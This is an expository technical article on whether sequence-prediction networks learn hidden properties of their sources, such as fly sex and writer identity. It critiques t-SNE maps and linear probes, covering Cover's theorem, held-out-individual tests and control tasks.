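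Real sources also have several properties at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes in parallel and gave each combination of their outputs its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five. A belief about their joint state would need 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process would need only 10 in total. During training the networks came to use about 10 dimensions, with each belief in its own set of directions at right angles to the others. This result is encouraging for linear probes and goes beyond what the identifiability theorems guarantee, though it concerns groups of directions rather than single units. Separate beliefs lose information when the hidden variables remain correlated given the observations, as sex and body size may. In such cases the networks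 still tended to learn separate beliefs first, then added dimensions later in training.

In the most realistic test so far, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary text while a program added one of eight fixed vectors to its internal state at each token (a word or word fragment). The program kept the same vector for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to a neighbouring one on a ring of eight. A new transformer, trained from scratch on the text alone, encoded some information about which vector was in use. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model identified the correct vector 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the new transformer identified it 57.7 per cent of the time and matched the ideal observer's beliefs with R² = 0.49.

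A network could reach much of that score without learning how the variable changes. A control network, trained on text in which the vector could jump to any of the other seven, reached R² = 0.41 on the same documents. Before the first change in each document, when the variable behaves like a fixed attribute, the two networks were indistinguishable. Each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the vector, roughly two and a half to five times as much as each turn in the fly example.

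### Planetary orbits

A model can predict accurately without learning what researchers expect it to learn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems with R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, those positions depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities, so the researchers asked whether the transformer had learned to use these quantities.

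Their method, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a network generalises after a little further training. In its simplest form, the researcher assigns 0 or 1 at random to each true state, trains the network on 100 examples, records its answers on other inputs, and repeats the procedure with 100 different assignments. If the network works with the true state, inputs in the same state should receive the same answer, while inputs in different states should often receive different ones. Writing m(x) for the network's answer and φ(x) for the true state, the two scores are

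R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. This method tests whether the network relies on the state when learning something new, which a linear probe does not test.

For orbits, which have continuous states, they used a version of the test based on distances between answers. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to output the strength of the gravitational force, then searched for a formula that described its outputs. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true state.

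Vafa and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. In the original experiment, the force depended on the planet's mass, but the planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly did. An ideal predictor therefore had little need to encode that mass, which might have explained the network's poor result.

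They also tested networks on a walker moving along a line of five positions and on the board game Othello. The scores below are for networks that started from random weights and for networks that had first learned to predict the next move.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
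| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

Learning to predict improved the recurrent networks' results on the line by both measures. In Othello, it made every network worse at distinguishing boards, although about 90 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. An ideal predictor would distinguish such boards because they lead to different games later, and the transformer trained on Elman's bit stream did distinguish the corresponding beliefs. But the process behind that stream has only 36 beliefs, while Othello has an enormous number of boards. The tests also differ, because a network could encode a distinction that a linear map can read without generalising from it.

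In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit network's design had prevented it from learning the force law. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own initially random vector, so it had to learn which positions were close together. After training, position could be read linearly from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute accurately. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs to stop errors from building up.

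The outcome depended on how many past positions the network received. With two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100, it recovered the properties of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. The network also made more accurate predictions with the longer window. A planet's ellipse is constant while the force on it changes continually, so the network with the longer window had encoded fixed attributes of its source, though not the quantities that Vafa and colleagues had looked for.

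The reply does not fully answer the original criticism, because it used simpler orbits, with one planet and a star of constant mass, and linear probes instead of the inductive-bias probe. Its results also show that a good probe score can mislead. A network that seems to predict by fitting ellipses still gave an R² of 0.9 for force, which would look impressive in a study of animals.

### From artificial sources to real recordings

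These experiments show that training on next-step prediction alone can produce a belief about a hidden source, in recurrent networks as well as transformers, but they can't show that this happens when the source is a fly or a writer. Shai, Marzen and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and generated fresh sequences throughout training, whereas a laboratory may have recordings of only a few dozen animals, which a network could partly memorise. In most of the artificial data, the hidden variable was also the only thing worth inferring. Jerpelea's network, which also had to learn the other patterns in English, recovered much less of the hidden variable.

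The researchers also chose the hidden variable themselves, and nothing else in the data varied with it by accident. In recordings of real flies, other things may vary with sex, so a network could accurately infer the source of a recording without representing the fly's sex.

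## The fruit fly and handwriting experiment of 2016

Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues applied next-step prediction to real flies and handwriting, where nobody knows the rules that generate the data. They designed their network to predict movement and to recognise actions from a few labelled examples, but their findings about sex and writer identity come from versions they trained on prediction alone. Eyjolfsdottir's doctoral thesis, *Computational Methods for Behavior Analysis* (2017), describes the same experiment with further measurements and more detail about the training.

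### Two paths joined by diagonal links

The network has two stacks of recurrent layers. The upward stack takes the animal's movement x_i and its view of its surroundings v_i at step i, and passes them from the bottom layer to the top:

h^1_i = f([x_i, v_i], h^1_{i−1})

h^l_i = f(h^{l−1}_i, h^l_{i−1})

The superscript gives the layer and the subscript the time step. The function f is a gated recurrent unit, with the new input as its first argument and its own previous state as its second. The downward stack starts at the top layer, L, and ends in a prediction of the next movement:

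ĥ^L_{i+1} = f(h^L_i, ĥ^L_i)

ĥ^l_{i+1} = f([ĥ^{l+1}_{i+1}, h^l_i], ĥ^l_i)

x̂_{i+1} = g(ĥ^1_{i+1})

where g is a linear function. The term h^l_i in the middle equation is the diagonal link. It connects each layer of the upward stack to the same layer of the downward stack, one time step later. Without these links, all information would have to climb to the top and come back down, as in an ordinary recurrent network with twice as many layers.

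The idea comes from the ladder network, which Valpola (2014) proposed for autoencoders in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*. An autoencoder converts its input into an internal representation and reconstructs the input from it. If all the information passes through the top layer, that layer has to represent every detail, because any omission worsens the reconstruction. Valpola added shortcuts from the layers that convert the input to the matching layers that reconstruct it. The lower layers can then supply a face's position, orientation and size, while the top layer represents only that it is a face. *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images* (2014) tested the idea on photographs. With shortcuts, the higher layers seemed to contain only features that stay the same when details change, whereas those of a regular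 autoencoder mixed a few such features with many details.

Valpola also warned that a network can copy its input across the lowest shortcut and ignore the higher layers, so he added noise to the input to make copying less useful. The 2016 network predicts the next movement instead of reconstructing the current one, so copying works well only for quantities that hardly change, such as body length.

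### Prediction in 51 bins

A fly that meets an obstacle may turn left or right. A network that outputs a single number would do best, by squared error, to predict the average of the two, which is to walk straight into it. Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues therefore divided the range of each motion feature into 51 bins and had the network give a probability to every bin. The loss for one step is the sum over features d:

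−Σ_d log p_d(bin containing x^d_{i+1})

A fly has eight motion features, each divided into 51 bins, so the network outputs 408 probabilities at each step. Giving all bins equal probability would produce a loss of ln 51, or 3.93 nats, per feature.

The fly data came from one 17-minute video of ten males and ten females in a shared arena. At 30 frames per second, that gives about 600,000 observations across the 20 flies. The handwriting data contained about 1.5 million pen positions from 45 writers. The fly network had two layers per stack, with 100 units per layer, and the handwriting network had three layers per stack, with 200 units per layer.

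Each 50-step training window covered only 1.7 seconds of a fly's movement or, at roughly 20 pen positions per letter, two and a half letters of handwriting. But the thesis describes a way to let the network use older information. Instead of starting each window with a hidden state of zero, it used the hidden state the network had computed for that moment on its previous pass through the data. The hidden state could therefore accumulate evidence over much longer periods, although the training signal that adjusted the weights reached back only 50 steps.

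### What appeared in each layer

To find out what the layers encoded, the researchers ran recordings through the trained networks and collected the hidden states. They used t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) to turn each layer's states into a two-dimensional map, in which each point represents one fly or writer at one moment. They coloured the points by known properties and looked for properties whose colours formed separate groups.

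In the handwriting network, stroke length formed clear groups in the low layers but not in the high ones. Characters grouped best in the middle and top layers of the upward stack. Writer identity was "extremely well clustered" in the top layer of the downward stack but not in the low layers. Similarly, in the fly network, wing extension, a male courtship movement, was clearest in the low layers, while males and females separated well in the top layer of the downward stack. The sexes were thoroughly mixed on the maps of the raw input and the network's output.

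The researchers also trained a handwriting network without diagonal links. Writer identity did not appear in any of its six layers. Their explanation, which follows Valpola's reasoning, is that without these shortcuts every layer has to carry the details of the pen's motion, which leaves less room for other information.

The links had little effect on prediction accuracy. The table gives the results on test data from the fly video. The figure for equal probabilities implies about 3,790 test steps, and dividing each figure by this number gives the loss per step.

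| Predictor of fly movement | Negative log-likelihood | Nats per step |
|---|---|---|
| All bins equally likely | 119,212 | 31.45 |
| Bin frequencies in the training data | 75,312 | 19.87 |
| Network without recurrence | 74,524 | 19.66 |
| Last movement, smoothed | 72,256 | 19.07 |
| Standard recurrent network | 57,917 | 15.28 |
| Network without diagonal links | 57,903 | 15.28 |
| Full network | 57,798 | 15.25 |

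Recurrence reduced the loss by more than 4 nats per step, while the diagonal links reduced it by only 0.03 nats, or 0.2 per cent of the total. For handwriting, the thesis compares networks of 15 sizes with and without the links. Their average loss for predicting movement was 0.0565 with the links and 0.0577 without them, a difference of 2 per cent. These networks also learned to label characters, so they are not the ones used to make the maps.

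Two networks can thus predict almost equally well and still arrange their hidden states very differently. This agrees with the theoretical result that a low loss is weak evidence that a network encodes its source. It also suggests that the writer clusters result more from the architecture than from any pressure to predict well. But the paper describes only one handwriting network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed to the contrast.

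### A synthetic fly with known rules

The researchers also wrote a program that moved an artificial fly around a rectangular chamber containing one object. The fly walked forward with some random variation, turned away from walls and approached the object when it was in view. It then extended its left or right wing at random and turned away, alternating between left and right.

After training on these movements, the network generated its own movements by using each prediction as its next input. One hidden unit tracked which wing the simulated fly extended. Another switched between negative and positive values as the fly turned left or right at the object. The alternating turns are a good test of memory because the network can predict the next turn only if it retains the direction of the last one. The fly chooses a wing at random, so a unit can track the choice only after the fly makes it.

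This is evidence that single units can follow rules in the program that generated the data. But it consists of plots for two of the network's 400 units, with no measure of how closely they followed the rules or how the other units behaved. It also concerns choices that the fly makes repeatedly. Testing for a fixed attribute would have required at least two artificial flies with different habits, and there was only one.

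### How t-SNE draws a map

The evidence for sex and writer identity depends on t-SNE, which tries to keep each point close to the points that were its neighbours in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. For every point i, it turns the distance to each other point j into a probability:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

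Here d_ij is the distance between two hidden states, measured across all 100 or 200 units. A setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count, determines the width σ_i. The algorithm averages p(j | i) and p(i | j) and rescales the result to obtain P_ij, the similarity of the two points in the original data. It calculates their similarity on the map from the distance r_ij between them there:

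Q_ij = (1 + r_ij²)^−1 / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + r_kl²)^−1

Finally, it moves the points around to reduce

Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

which penalises a map most for placing close neighbours far apart. The algorithm never receives the writers' names or the flies' sexes, so a clear separation by colour is not something that the researchers put into the map. It still needs careful interpretation.

### What the maps cannot establish

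Adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p(j | i) by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose moments from the same writer are a distance of 1 apart and moments from different writers are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. These differ by only 1.5 per cent, yet t-SNE can draw the same map.

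Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that any clustered data set has counterparts with arbitrarily weak clusters but the same possible t-SNE maps. They measured cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.01. They also built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real data set of 2,638 cells, whose map was hard to tell from the original's.

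Independent noise in many hidden units increases all the squared distances by a similar amount, which has little effect on a t-SNE map. This makes t-SNE useful for finding faint patterns, so a map can show widely separated writers even when identity accounts for very little of the variation in the hidden state.

Even with this proof, the map is reasonable evidence that moments with similar hidden states tended to come from the same writer. The weakly clustered counterparts keep distances in the same order, so each point has the same nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues also cite proofs that t-SNE displays round, well-separated clusters correctly.

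Other results make the details of such maps less trustworthy. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points, all the same distance apart, and produced strikingly different maps by changing the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. In another test, they added one point at the centre of 400 points in two clusters. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. According to *FUnc-SNE* (2025), t-SNE tends to tear continuous shapes apart where the data are sparse, and changing the perplexity can move the tears. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that the method can create clusters that are not in the data.

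A t-SNE plot can also miss real clusters, which matters for the network without diagonal links. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to display, and changing the perplexity did not solve the problem. The missing writer clusters therefore do not prove that the network lacked information about the writer. That information could have been in a few directions of the hidden state, where a linear probe might have found it, while larger variations in pen movement determined which points were neighbours.

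### A numerical measure from the same maps

The thesis adds a measure of how well each layer separates writers and characters. It divides the layer's t-SNE map into squares and counts the points from each class a. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a class at a given place on the map:

P(a | S) = P(S | a) · P(a) / P(S)

P(S | a) is the two-dimensional histogram of points from class a, P(S) is the histogram of all points, and P(a) is the overall share of class a. If a square contains eight points from one writer and two from another, the writers' probabilities for that square are 0.8 and 0.2.

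Eyjolfsdottir plots the mean probability for each of the six layers, on an axis from 0.1 to 0.5. In the network with diagonal links, the top layer of the downward stack separates writers much better than any layer of the network without those links. Only the second layer of the upward stack separates characters clearly.

The measure shows that the difference between the networks does not depend on a subjective reading of the colours. But it uses the positions of points on the map, not the original hidden states, so any distortion from t-SNE affects the score. The score also depends on the size of the squares. A square that contains a single point gives its writer a probability of 1, so a fine enough grid would produce high scores even on a random map. The calculation does not use held-out individuals, so it does not show whether a pattern found in some flies applies to others.

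### Body size as an alternative explanation

Three of the eight motion features in the fly data measure size (the length of the body and of each wing). The other five describe forward, sideways and turning movement and the angles of the two wings. The network receives all eight as input and predicts all eight.

Female fruit flies are larger than males. Pal, Avellaneda and colleagues (2025), in *Cell type specific allometry controls sex-differences in Drosophila body size*, found that the main flight muscles have about 50 per cent more volume in females. *Rapamycin supplementation of Drosophila melanogaster larvae results in less viable adults with smaller cells* reports that females had bodies 12 to 14 per cent larger. Eyjolfsdottir's histogram of body lengths in the 2016 video has two peaks, one for each sex. A network that encoded only body length could therefore separate males from females.

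The tracking software estimates body length separately in each frame, with some error. In a sharper video of other flies, the median error was 0.1 mm for animals a few millimetres long. A fly's average length over many frames should predict its next measurement better than the latest measurement alone, so a network can reduce its loss by storing an estimate of each fly's length.

The paper's strongest evidence that the separation by sex isn't simply carried over from the input is that the sexes are mixed on the input map. They separate only in a later layer, so the network must have reorganised the information in some way. But the separation could still come from body length, which is only one of 152 inputs. The others are the remaining motion features and the fly's view of its surroundings, with 72 values for other flies and 72 for walls.

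A simplified calculation shows how a t-SNE map could mix the sexes even when one input identifies sex perfectly. Suppose that all the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, and that body length is −1 for every male and +1 for every female. Two moments from flies of the same sex then have an average squared distance of 302, and two from flies of opposite sexes have an average of 306. If the other inputs are Gaussian, these squared distances vary with a standard deviation of about 35, so the difference of 4 hardly affects which points are neighbours, and the map would mix the sexes. If a later layer discarded most of the rapidly changing inputs but kept body length, the sexes would separate on its map.

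The diagonal links, however, can deliver the current body length directly to the lowest layer of the downward stack, so the top layer has little need to represent it. If body length behaved like stroke length in the handwriting network, it would be clearest in the low layers. The researchers could have checked this by colouring the maps by body length, but the published fly maps show only sex and wing extension.

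Behaviour could also explain the separation. Maps of the flies' relative positions in the thesis show that males usually had other flies in front of them and females had them behind, because males chased females. Males, but not females, also occasionally raised a wing to nearly 90 degrees. A network that encoded these habits would be separating the sexes by behaviour, which is closer to the paper's claim than separating them by size.

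One male offers a way to distinguish these explanations. Eyjolfsdottir noticed that male number 5 did not seem to chase females and was apparently chased himself. If the top layer mainly encodes size, and he was a normal size for a male, his hidden states should fall among those of the other males. If it mainly encodes chasing, they should be closer to the females'. A map coloured by individual fly would show where they fall. One fly would not be conclusive, and a more thorough test would statistically remove the effect of size.

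### Writers and documents

The main difficulty with the handwriting data is that each of the 45 documents in the paper's data table has only one writer. Anything specific to a document, such as the position of the whiteboard, the pen or the writer's posture that day, therefore varies with the writer's identity. A network that recognised recording conditions could produce the same clusters. The fly data have less of this problem because all 20 flies appeared in one video, with the same camera and lighting.

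Each writer's document probably combined several forms. The researchers labelled 12,049 letters from ten writers, or about 1,200 each. Their data source, the *IAM On-Line Handwriting Database*, contains 86,272 words on some 1,700 forms, an average of about 51 words, or perhaps 250 letters, per form. Combining forms reduces the concern about the subject or layout of a particular page, but not about conditions that stayed the same while someone filled in all their forms.

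The database has about eight forms per writer, so researchers could test whether a writer's hidden states are similar from one form to another. Forms from different days would be best, because forms from a single session share recording conditions. The paper's maps combine all of a writer's data and do not show this comparison.

Even if the clusters reflect who is writing, they may do so through a simple feature of the handwriting. Normalising each writer's movements reduced differences in speed but did not correct for slant or the number of pen positions per letter. Either could help identify a writer, and a running average of slant would stay fairly constant through a document.

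The maps of stroke length partly address this concern. Stroke length does not form clear groups in the top layer, so the writer clusters do not simply sort moments by the length of the current stroke. But that layer could still encode a writer's average stroke length. A map coloured by the current stroke would not reveal the average, because a person who usually makes long strokes also makes short ones. The published maps do not test slant.

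### Neighbouring moments

Hidden states usually change gradually, so those from consecutive moments of one person's writing will often be close together on a map. This alone can produce patches of a single colour. In the extreme case, each patch could be one short stretch of writing, and patches from the same person could have nothing in common.

Consecutive moments are also related in the low layers and in the network without diagonal links, but neither shows clear writer clusters, so gradual change alone is not enough to produce them. It could still contribute if the top layer changes more slowly than the others, which is plausible for gated units. Neither the paper nor the thesis compares the maps with those of an untrained network or excludes neighbouring moments.

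If a writer's moments from the beginning and end of a document fall in the same region of the map, the hidden state must encode something that lasted throughout. Many small, scattered patches would suggest only gradual change in the hidden state. P(a | S) cannot distinguish these cases, because it is high wherever one writer dominates a square, however many patches that writer has.

The result for sex is less vulnerable to this problem. Gradual change could give each of the 20 flies its own patches, but it would not place the ten males near each other and away from the females. Something the males shared must have caused this, either their size, their behaviour or both. To find out whether the separation extends to other flies, a researcher would need to fit a classifier for sex to the hidden states of some flies and test it on the rest.

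## Linear probes and the controls they need

A linear probe can test whether a pattern found in 20 flies holds for new flies, which a map of hidden states cannot do, because the probe makes a prediction for each new fly that is either right or wrong. But with 20 flies and 100 hidden units, a probe can usually learn to separate any ten flies from the other ten, so a high score means little until we know which flies the researcher held out for testing.

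### Fitting and scoring a probe

Let h be a hidden state from the frozen network. A probe for sex turns it into a probability:

p(male | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The vector w contains one weight per hidden unit and b is a constant. The researcher finds the values that minimise

−(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | h_i) + λ‖w‖²

over n training examples, where y_i is the true sex for example i. The first term is the same kind of loss that trained the network. The second is regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength λ the researcher sets. Without it, a probe that separates the training data perfectly can go on lowering its loss for ever by increasing its weights. The researcher should choose λ using training data only, since choosing it by test score inflates that score. For more than two classes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use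 a matrix with one row of weights per class, and the same design would work for 45 writers.

An example can be a single frame or an average over a whole recording. The 2016 video contains about 30,000 frames of each fly but only 20 flies, so the real sample size for a fixed attribute such as sex is 20.

A score also needs a chance level to compare it with. If 90 per cent of frames come from one strain, a probe that always names that strain is 90 per cent accurate. Macro-F1 exposes this kind of failure. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's answers naming that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the probe finds. Then

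F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over classes. The probe that always names the common strain gets 0.95 for that strain and 0 for the other, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The chance level for macro-F1 depends on how one guesses, however. With two equally common classes, coin flips score about 0.5 and a constant answer scores 0.33. It is safer to measure chance by fitting the probe to shuffled labels.

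### Information and access to it

Processing never adds information, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, so no probe can find more about a fly's sex in the hidden state than the recording contained. The formal version is the data processing inequality:

I(sex; hidden state) ≤ I(sex; movements)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

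Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) conclude from this, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT, the text-trained transformer they studied. Their argument assumes that BERT gives every sentence its own distinct set of vectors. A powerful enough probe could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors would hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

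The argument applies less neatly to the fly network because that network can lose information. Fifty steps of 152 inputs make 7,600 numbers, and if these vary freely, a smooth function cannot compress them into the 100 units of one layer without loss. Even if we found that some of the information survived, we still wouldn't know whether the network had done anything useful with it.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements suggest that probes do not measure total information in practice. They compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages. It was lower in most of the others, which should be impossible if BERT's vector identifies the word. The probes did not have enough data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers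 should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but left open how to define ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure how much the best member of that family gains from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

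H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. For linear predictions with Gaussian errors, the difference reduces to R² multiplied by the variance of Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information to a message but makes it usable.

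Linearly usable information can also increase from one layer of a network to the next. In the earlier example, two hidden units are each +1 or −1, and their signs match for males and differ for females. The pair contains 0.69 nats about sex, but the best linear probe by log loss sets both weights to zero and gives every fly a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is zero. (A linear boundary can still classify three quarters of the flies correctly, so accuracy and log loss can disagree.) If the next layer multiplies the two units, the product is +1 for every male and −1 for every female, and the usable information rises to 0.69 nats. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way.

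A linear probe can show whether a network has made an attribute easier to decode, which the data processing inequality does not settle. Courtship, for example, is a pattern across many frames, so no weighted sum of one frame's measurements can detect it. If a weighted sum of hidden units can, the network has done part of the computation needed to detect courtship.

### Twenty flies and 184,756 ways to divide them

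If a network encodes only the identity of each fly, a linear probe for sex can still fit its training data perfectly, because its 100 weights are enough to store the sex labels of all 20 flies.

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the exact count. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which a plane through the origin can divide p points in N dimensions into two labelled classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. If a separating plane for the existing points can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so that division becomes two. Every other division remains one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) divisions are of the kind that doubles:

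C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Repeating this step down to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 · Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} binom(p − 1, i)

where binom(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from p − 1. Once N reaches p, the sum includes every term and C equals 2^p, which means that a plane can produce any labelling at all. For 20 flies the numbers are:

| Dimensions | Labellings a plane can produce | Share of all 1,048,576 |
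|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 15 | 1,038,504 | 99% |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 | 100% |

With 100 hidden units, the last row applies. It includes all 184,756 ways to label ten of the flies male and ten female, only one of which is correct.

The theorem requires the points to be in general position. For 20 flies and 100 units, this means no fly's average state is a weighted sum of the others' averages. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls the condition weak, and notes that if the points lie in a smaller subspace, the count still holds with that subspace's dimension. But *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) argues that the condition usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, and proves that a plane can then produce fewer labellings.

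For the flies, a little random variation in every unit would satisfy the condition. But if the flies differed mainly along five directions, planes that used only those directions could produce about 1 per cent of the labellings. Any other labelling would need large weights on tiny differences, which regularisation discourages. A well-regularised probe is therefore less prone to this problem than the theorem suggests, though still far from immune.

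Testing the probe on new frames of the same flies does not help. Suppose each fly's average state is random and unrelated to its sex, and that in every unit a fly varies around its average as widely as the averages differ between flies. Thousands of frames per fly are enough to estimate the averages well. The smallest weight vector that outputs +1 for ten chosen flies and −1 for the others then has a length of about √(20/79), or 0.5. A fly's own variation changes the output by about 0.5, which is half the distance to the boundary, so the probe classifies about 98 per cent of new frames correctly. If the flies varied twice as widely around their averages, it would still get 84 per cent right. On frames from other flies, it would score 50 per cent in both cases. The calculation assumes Gaussian variation that is independent between units, which real hidden states do not fully satisfy, but it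 shows how large the gap between the two tests can be.

### Testing on new flies

The remedy is to test the probe on individuals that were not used to fit it. With ten male and ten female flies, the researcher can set aside one of each sex, fit the probe to the other 18, predict the sex of the two set aside, and repeat until every fly has been set aside once.

With ten males and ten females, leaving out one fly at a time introduces a subtle error. When a male is left out, the training set has nine males and ten females, so a probe that detects no sex signal and predicts the more common class will label that male as female. It will also label each left-out female as male, and so score 0 out of 20 instead of the 10 expected by chance.

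Ideally, the network's own training data should also exclude the test flies, since the network may have memorised something about them. That is difficult with the 2016 video, because all 20 flies shared an arena and each fly's input included a view of the others. Recordings from separate arenas would be better.

To find the chance level, the researcher shuffles the labels between flies, keeping one label for all of a fly's frames, and repeats the whole procedure many times. Shuffling between individual frames makes the test far too lenient. With 10,000 independent test frames, nearly all scores for frame-shuffled labels would fall within one percentage point of 50 per cent. A score of 60 per cent on familiar flies would then look far above chance, even if the network encoded only identity. Shuffling between whole flies lets the shuffled probes use identity too, so it no longer gives the real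 labels an advantage.

A test on 20 flies is honest but imprecise. If the probe classifies k of n flies correctly, with p = k/n, the Wilson 95 per cent interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 18 correct out of 20, the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. The same accuracy with 200 flies would give 0.85 to 0.93. Guessing gets at least 14 of 20 right nearly 6 per cent of the time, so a probe needs 15 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. These figures are slightly optimistic because they are calculated as if the 20 predictions were independent, although the probes that made them shared most of their training flies.

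Comparing two probes gives even weaker evidence. Suppose a probe on the hidden state classifies 18 flies correctly and a probe on walking speed classifies 16 correctly. If they disagree about only two flies, the hidden-state probe is right about both, which would happen one time in four if the two probes were equally accurate.

Testing on held-out individuals also doesn't rule out a confound that all the males share. If the males were all recorded on one day and the females on another, a probe that detects the day would perfectly classify the sex of new flies from those days. The test set then also needs recordings from new days, with both sexes present on each.

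### Testing identity on new sessions

Identity probes need the opposite split. The same individuals have to appear in training and testing, because a probe that chooses between 45 writers can't correctly identify a forty-sixth. The test samples should instead come from different occasions than the training samples.

A random split of frames is the worst choice here. If 80 per cent of frames go to training, 96 per cent of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, only a thirtieth of a second away at 30 frames per second. Hidden states change little in that time, so the probe is tested on states nearly identical to those it was trained on. Holding back the end of each recording removes such neighbours, but a camera angle or a patch of light can still last the whole recording and so appear in both training and test frames.

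The better test fits the probe to some sessions and scores it on others. For example, a researcher with eight handwritten forms per writer could fit the probe to six and test it on two from another day. With 45 equally common writers, chance accuracy is 2.2 per cent. Individuals should also swap equipment between sessions, because if a mouse always lives in the same cage, testing on another day doesn't separate the effect of the mouse from that of the cage.

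Researchers can also test identity on unseen individuals by using the distance between hidden states to judge whether two recordings come from the same individual. The test must include pairs from the same individual in different sessions and pairs from different individuals in the same session. Otherwise, the distances could again reflect session rather than identity.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can gain from memorising identities, with words in place of flies. They used ELMo, whose hidden states let a probe identify parts of speech very accurately, and gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45. Each word kept its tag wherever it appeared. Most words in the test sentences also occurred in the training sentences, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word and recalling its tag. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as

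selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Even the linear probe got 71 per cent of the random tags right. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and weight penalties could improve selectivity, but dropout, a popular form of regularisation that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably do so.

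The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe predict the tag. In a fly network, the layer with the best score for sex might likewise be the one in which individual flies are easiest to recognise.

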